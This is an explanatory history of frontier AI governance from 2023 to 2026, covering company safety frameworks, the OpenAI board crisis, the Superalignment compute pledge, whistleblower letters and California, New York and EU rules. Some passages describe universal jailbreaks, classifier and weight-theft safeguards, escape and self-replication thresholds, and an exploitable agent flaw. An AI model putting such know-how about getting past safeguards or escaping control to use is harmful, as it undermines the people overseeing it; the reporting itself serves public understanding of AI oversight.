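The signatories seem to have had different dangers in mind. In statements the UK government published with the announcement, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spoke of international "red lines" beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was pleased that Britain and the industry had turned to what he considered the most pressing concerns, including misinformation, data security and bias. Nick Clegg of Meta talked mostly about the company's new open model,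 Llama 3.

The promise was potentially much more demanding for companies like Meta that publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Anthropic had acknowledged in its RSP that passing the required expert tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with ASL-3 abilities if the developer released its weights. A company that took its thresholds seriously might therefore have to stop publishing the weights of its best models, whereas one that sold access over the internet could add filters and keep selling it.

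Four more companies joined on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit. They were the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had just caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price, did not join, but it had signed a Chinese set of commitments with sixteen other companies in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these commitments used language similar to Seoul's, including on testing for severe threats, and saw a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. This weakens the common argument that Chinese companies would never make such commitments, though it does not show that they would keep them.

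### The exception for reckless rivals

The first RSP included an exception to Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI was useful for defence. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

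In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this with a much broader exception, in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". That developer could be an ordinary competitor, not only a rogue state or other obviously malicious actor. Catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first or show that its own AI would help with the defence. It would instead acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

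Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This argument is reasonable for biological weapons. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on Claude protect hardly anyone, and Anthropic may lose customers and influence to the more careless company. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the first version, in which Anthropic refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

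The argument is also much weaker for loss of control. Suppose two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping and causing a disaster. The risk is 1 percent with one model and 1.99 percent with both, so the second company nearly doubles it. If every developer reasons that its own contribution is small, none of them will stop. The new exception brought back the collective action problem that a unilateral promise was supposed to avoid. Anthropic appended a long list of notable changes to the second version but did not include this exception. In February 2026 it dropped the original form of its promise to pause.

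In the rewrite, Anthropic also tightened the burden of proof. It would now treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It defined the biological threshold more precisely, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use biological weapons. Testers would compare what an attacker with money and up to a year could achieve using the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources available in 2023.

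A new threshold covered models that speed up AI research itself. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years' average progress in one. From 2018 to 2024, Anthropic estimated, effective compute had grown each year by a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after the main training. The yearly growth was therefore

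$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35,$$

and two such years make $35^2$, or roughly a thousandfold. The third factor was an informal estimate, so the result is only a rough guide.

On the other hand, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six. The ability to self-replicate no longer triggered ASL-3. It became a "checkpoint" that called for further tests, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first chose did not justify the stricter safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could also approve interim measures if the proper safeguards were late, as long as the measures gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

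A company that finds it has set a safety threshold too low should raise it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing so for that reason or because its models are about to cross the threshold.

### Doubts about who would check

No one at Seoul was given the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. In a statement published by the UK government, Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but said that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

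Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* raised doubts about the commitments the same day. It pointed out that the companies could withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, although they were still supposed to give the details to trusted bodies such as their own governments. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before release, but Computer Weekly cited a Politico report from the previous month that three of them had yet to do so. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, a spokesperson for the British technology ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

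The companies' own frameworks had offered limited outside scrutiny. OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results at intervals set by its advisory group, or when its leaders or board asked. In one worked example, it promised an audit only if it could find qualified auditors. Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve outsiders. In the second version of its RSP, Anthropic promised that a third party would review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether its models were safe.

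Anthropic provided the fullest early evidence on compliance. In October 2024, after a year under its first RSP, it disclosed a small number of lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the trial tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy's wording arguably required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated its abilities. In one field, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to provide the sixfold buffer because it could not reliably predict one.

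Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk, and the three-day lapse surely did. The last two are more serious, because Anthropic could keep its promise to pause in time only if its tests found a model's full ability early enough. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it also decided which ones to report and how much they mattered, and it resolved two of the four partly by relaxing the rule.

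In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Six others had published none: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which had signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.ai, which signed later. IBM had summarized its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

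## Resignations at OpenAI and the defeat of California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Some of the first serious doubts about whether AI companies could regulate themselves came from their own directors and researchers, most of them at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

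Formally, the directors had strong power to check the company. The nonprofit controlled the business, most directors were independent and held no shares, and the board's duty was to the mission rather than to investors. OpenAI (2023) announced only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work.

They gave no examples, so people guessed. The next day, Fortune (2023) pointed to differences between Altman and Ilya Sutskever over how quickly to commercialise the technology. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal.

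Later evidence supports a narrower explanation for Altman's dismissal. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the previous board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence.

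Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), he describes a 52-page memo he wrote for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. One episode in the memo concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever conceded that he knew Altman's position on this only secondhand.

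Helen Toner, another of the four directors, testified at the trial that the problem was a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied being dishonest. The court dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right.

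The dispute mattered for safety, even though none of this supports the popular story that the directors had seen a dangerous model and tried to stop it. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company's models from its executives, so if they can't believe the chief executive, they can't judge whether a release is safe.

The directors also found that, although they had the legal power to dismiss Altman, they could not keep the employees OpenAI depended on. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman. In Sutskever's account, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks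 soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Altman returned as chief executive after four days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

### The pledge of 20 percent

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company admitted it did not know how to do this. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to put it to work on the problem. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to support the work, pledging "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

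The pledge covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more. According to a person familiar with the team, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody had explained how to count the 20 percent. It could mean 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, 14 to 17 of the 20 percentage points would come in the final year, and nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

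Still, six people familiar with the work told Kahn the team never got anything close to 20 percent. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. Five of the six said access got worse after the November crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only leader with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth said access had been a problem from the start. All six spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

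Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Campbell, a former employee, later gave a different date at the Musk trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both Superalignment and her own team, AGI Readiness. The reports from May are probably right about Superalignment, since journalists wrote them within days.

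Only Leike clearly resigned over safety, though people often treat his and Sutskever's departures as one protest. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He may have had some reason to be tactful, since he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, had joined Anthropic, and that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August.

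Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones, and said they would accept delaying a release if a model did not meet their safety bar (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). This is a defensible position about research, because methods that nobody can try on a real system may prove useless, and a separate team can become isolated from the people who build the products.

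The question about computing power remained unanswered, so Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues put it to OpenAI in a letter that July (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI answered that it was keeping the promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original wording partly supports this, as OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the pledge was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. When Altman restated the promise in August, in a post that NDTV reproduced, he described it as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". Under that definition, OpenAI could count much of the routine work of preparing a product for release. OpenAI may not have broken the letter of its pledge,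 but it abandoned the project that the pledge was supposed to support.

### The right to warn

Few former employees could have talked about any of this safely. Kahn found that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised the company in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the equity. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, Altman said that he had not known of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI would change its paperwork and had never used the clause, though such a clause can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it.

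On June 4, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that, with so little government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers the signatories worried about were legal.

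They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with anyone's equity. It would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets were protected. And it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

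Companies had most reason to resist the fourth principle, because an employee can misjudge a danger or reveal too much about a model's defences. The signatories allowed for this by agreeing to use internal and official channels first, once adequate ones existed. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March, but it did not guarantee a route to regulators and independent experts. William Saunders, a signatory, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that people should be able to get a concern addressed without having to trust the company to handle it alone.

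OpenAI made some concessions. It told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement terms unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators had also asked whether it would stop using other penalties, such as barring critics from the private sales in which staff can sell their shares. Instead of answering that question, OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

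### What SB 1047 would have required

Meanwhile, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have protected AI whistleblowers and made several of the companies' voluntary promises binding. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. The bill applied to a company that modified such a model only if the company used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ further operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Probably none of the models on the market that summer met the main thresholds, though the next generation might.

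The bill targeted "critical harms". These included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and comparable harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security plan, and be able to shut the model down completely. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every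 year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages.

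Wiener had softened the bill in August, largely in response to Anthropic. He dropped a proposed regulator and criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

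The prominent computer scientists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all endorsed the right-to-warn letter, supported the bill and considered it a bare minimum. Wiener's main argument was that the large developers had already promised to test their models for severe dangers, so a law would add little burden for honest companies and would stop the others from skimping on safety. This is a good answer to the collective action problem, at least among companies that do business in California, all of which the bill would have covered wherever they were based.

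Industry opponents such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would burden start-ups. The $100 million threshold made that unlikely for start-ups training their own models, but many build on models that larger companies give away, and those companies might stop publishing the weights if they could be liable for how others used them. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, feared that universities would lose access to these models for the same reason. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, argued that governments should regulate harmful uses rather than a general-purpose technology. His argument works well for fraud or biased hiring software, but less well for biological weapons, because using one is already a crime and safeguards are meant to prevent that crime.

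OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Congress was not close to passing a national standard, though one would have been simpler. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who had signed the June letter, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed it.

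Meta and Google also opposed the bill, and Meta had the most at stake in the dispute over published weights. Anthropic would not endorse the first versions, but after the August changes Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. Musk, whose company xAI the law would also have covered, called it a "tough call" and said that California should probably pass the bill.

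OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although they had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to hold back models that were too dangerous. These positions were not quite contradictory, because the promise left each company to judge itself, while the bill would have let a court decide that a company had been careless.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or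 with sensitive data.

Newsom's point about size was partly right. The bill's computing threshold had the same weakness as the one in Biden's order, and because of the cost test, a model that became cheaper to train could drop out of the law altogether. But that was a reason to widen the bill or update its thresholds, while most of its opponents in industry thought it already covered too much. His point about settings is weaker for the dangers the bill addressed, because a general-purpose chatbot that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous wherever somebody uses it. Newsom asked Li and other academics to help the state develop rules with a firmer basis in evidence, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law.

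## Washington turns to competition while states and the EU legislate, 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. Companies no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs or share the results of their red-team tests. Three days later Trump signed a new order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. For the rest of the year his administration tried to remove rules on AI, eventually including state rules, while California, New York and the European Union wrote the first binding rules for frontier models.

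### From safety to opportunity

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy in February at the third international AI summit, in Paris. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that he wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come first (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). He warned that heavy regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies tend to ask for safety rules that suit them. Both points had some merit. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown a few weeks earlier that American developers had a smaller lead than most people assumed, and the fixed costs of compliance do burden small firms more than Google.

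The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. They had different reasons, and the British government complained that the text contained too little about national security and the harder questions of global governance. That same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long.

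Despite their new names, both institutes kept testing models for severe dangers, with the companies' consent. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. But after the revocation, American testers had only the access that companies chose to give them.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July, with more than 90 proposed federal actions. Most were meant to speed up the construction of data centres and power plants, the adoption of AI in government and industry, and the export of American technology. The plan also encouraged developers to publish their models' weights and suggested steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But it also called for national security evaluations of frontier models by CAISI, research on understanding and controlling AI systems,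 and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to build a pathogen. The administration evidently took some of the severe risks seriously but did not want to impose duties on developers because of them.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It added a provision that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter.

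Under the full framework, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than those in the footnote Anthropic had added to its own policy six months earlier, which let it lower its safeguards if it acknowledged the overall risk and lobbied for regulation.

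But the conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival has made a dangerous model freely available, a second one adds less risk, so the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet. Staying more protective than the rival is also easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. And OpenAI does not need the clause to take rivals into account, because its Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor in ordinary release decisions.

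OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. It planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating influence operations, saying the framework was for sudden or irreversible harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It also began to track models' ability to improve AI. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if, for several months, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. At that point OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Like the old framework, the new one included a promise to stop, though only for dangers well beyond any OpenAI thought its models posed.

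### How long should testing take?

Four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had had six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless". The Financial Times based its report on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

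OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Another reason for shorter testing, according to its framework, is that developers can now improve a model substantially without a big new training run, so they release models more often, and six months of testing for each would be impractical. A week may be enough for a modest update of a model that testers already know well.

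It is less likely to be enough for a model that can do something new. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an idea of the pressure on testing. ChatGPT agent, released that July, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by itself. The company reports that seven outside biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. Two virologists from SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, attacked it for about ten hours. During SecureBio's tests the product apparently changed, and began to answer after about fifteen seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long series of searches. Its scores on two tests then fell below those of an older model. With more time, SecureBio could presumably have run those tests again.

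### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can judge a company's testing only from what it publishes, mainly a report called a system card or model card that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In 2025 several companies released important models before these reports were ready.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card with it. On April 2 a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. According to the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers on April 28 but did not name them. Google published a longer report in late June.

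In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI. Google DeepMind told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that it was keeping its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The reply was true but omitted that Google gave the institute the model only after the public release, as the company had told TIME.

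Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. In Seoul and at the White House, companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not by the day of release. Google had also called this version a preview, and the lawmakers asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. The complaint about outside testing is stronger, because Google had promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models, and in April it did not answer when reporters asked about this.

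OpenAI also published the card for deep research, its tool for writing long research reports, weeks after the product came out. It published no card for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as too short. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies could not keep even their most basic promises, legislators would have to set requirements that companies "can't shirk".

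xAI went further and released Grok 4 in July without any card. Days earlier, a previous version of Grok had praised Hitler in public posts on X, for which xAI apologised. The company had not made the White House commitments, but it had made the Seoul ones, and it did not answer questions from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who advises xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whose criticism Futurism reported, said that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor but that this was not about competition. Competitors do have an interest in such complaints, though here anyone could confirm the facts.

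xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a last-updated date of August 20, six weeks after the release. It explains why people had wanted to see one. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 answered between 60 and 71 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the version, where human experts managed 22 percent. It also beat the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and it judged the overall risk to be low. That judgement may have been right, but for six weeks people outside the company had no way to examine it.

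Competition between the companies probably explains this more than the change of government in Washington does, though Nolan and Kahn name political change as one possible cause. Anthropic had already loosened its policy with regard to rivals in October 2024, before Trump won the election, and the researchers who left OpenAI that year had complained of the same pressure to ship products. The companies also kept writing safety documents, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

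### The first thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic became the first company to release a model under the stricter safeguards in its own framework. It launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the existing ASL-2 rules.

Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not shown that it was. Under the rules the company had adopted in October 2024, that uncertainty was enough to justify the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had examined before. Anthropic had also decided in advance to use the safeguards for its next leading model, so that it could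 practise with them before they became essential. It kept the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

The new safeguards against misuse focused on biological weapons and universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and a universal one works reliably for a long series of questions. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps over a long period, so one leaked fact is of little use to an attacker. Its main defence was Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and exempted some vetted organisations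 from the classifiers.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a requirement that two people approve access to them. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so a thief who must copy them slowly is more likely to get caught. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary.

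OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, when it released ChatGPT agent, its first product rated "High" for biological risk (Fortune (2025)). Under its framework, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but was taking a precautionary approach. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI thought that the small improvements from one model to the next could add up to crossing it without any single test showing it.

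The rating required OpenAI to have stronger security and misuse protections in place before release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of biological requests. A fast classifier checked conversations for biological content and passed suspicious ones to a slower reasoning model, which could block the answer. OpenAI could also suspend users who kept trying. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave the main reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August.

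The test results were mixed, which made the evidence hard to interpret. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very difficult questions that depended on finding obscure publications. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But on fifteen hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, it scored above 63 percent, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but below the 80 percent that the experts reached by consensus. The seven outside experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes, but they also found mistakes that could set a moderately experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

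All these tests measure knowledge, whereas the thresholds concern what a person with little training could do in a laboratory. To prove that a model had crossed its threshold, a company would have to watch novices make a weapon with the model's help and fail without it, which nobody can responsibly do. Researchers can instead have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, but such studies take months and still leave doubt about whether novices could make a weapon. It is easier to show that a model is safely below a threshold while it fails simple tests, but once it passes them, the company knows only that the model might be dangerous.

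Given this doubt, both companies chose caution, even though filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate researchers. This is good evidence that if-then commitments can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that they would hold under pressure, because in both cases the safeguards were ready and neither company had to delay a release for long, if at all. Precaution did at least become routine, and in August 2026 OpenAI rated an ordinary update of ChatGPT's models High for both biology and cybersecurity.

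### The attempt to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding.

Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones, and that a technology sold nationwide needs one national standard. In March, OpenAI had asked the administration for relief from state laws. But the proposal contained no national standard, so there might have been no rules at all for ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "too blunt an instrument" and wanted a federal transparency requirement first. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors also opposed it. Many of these opponents cared mainly about children's safety, consumer fraud or states' rights, and little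 about catastrophic risk.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators were less opposed to the idea than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a softer five-year version with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, but withdrew her support because she thought it still left children and musicians exposed. After the deal collapsed, Cruz also voted to remove the provision. Still, the vote showed that Congress would not block state laws without offering something in their place. Republican leaders tried again to block those laws in the autumn, through the annual defence bill, but failed.

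Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered most onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money. It called for a bill to replace state rules with a light national framework, though that bill would spare state laws on child safety. The order could not repeal state laws itself, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act about a week later. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a national law on frontier AI.

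### Three sets of rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. After the veto, Newsom appointed experts who recommended that the state begin by requiring companies to disclose more, and SB 53 drew on their report. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or made a testing agreement with the federal government.

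The *Code of Practice for general-purpose AI*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which already binds them. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

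| | EU Code, with the AI Act behind it | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can fine since August 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
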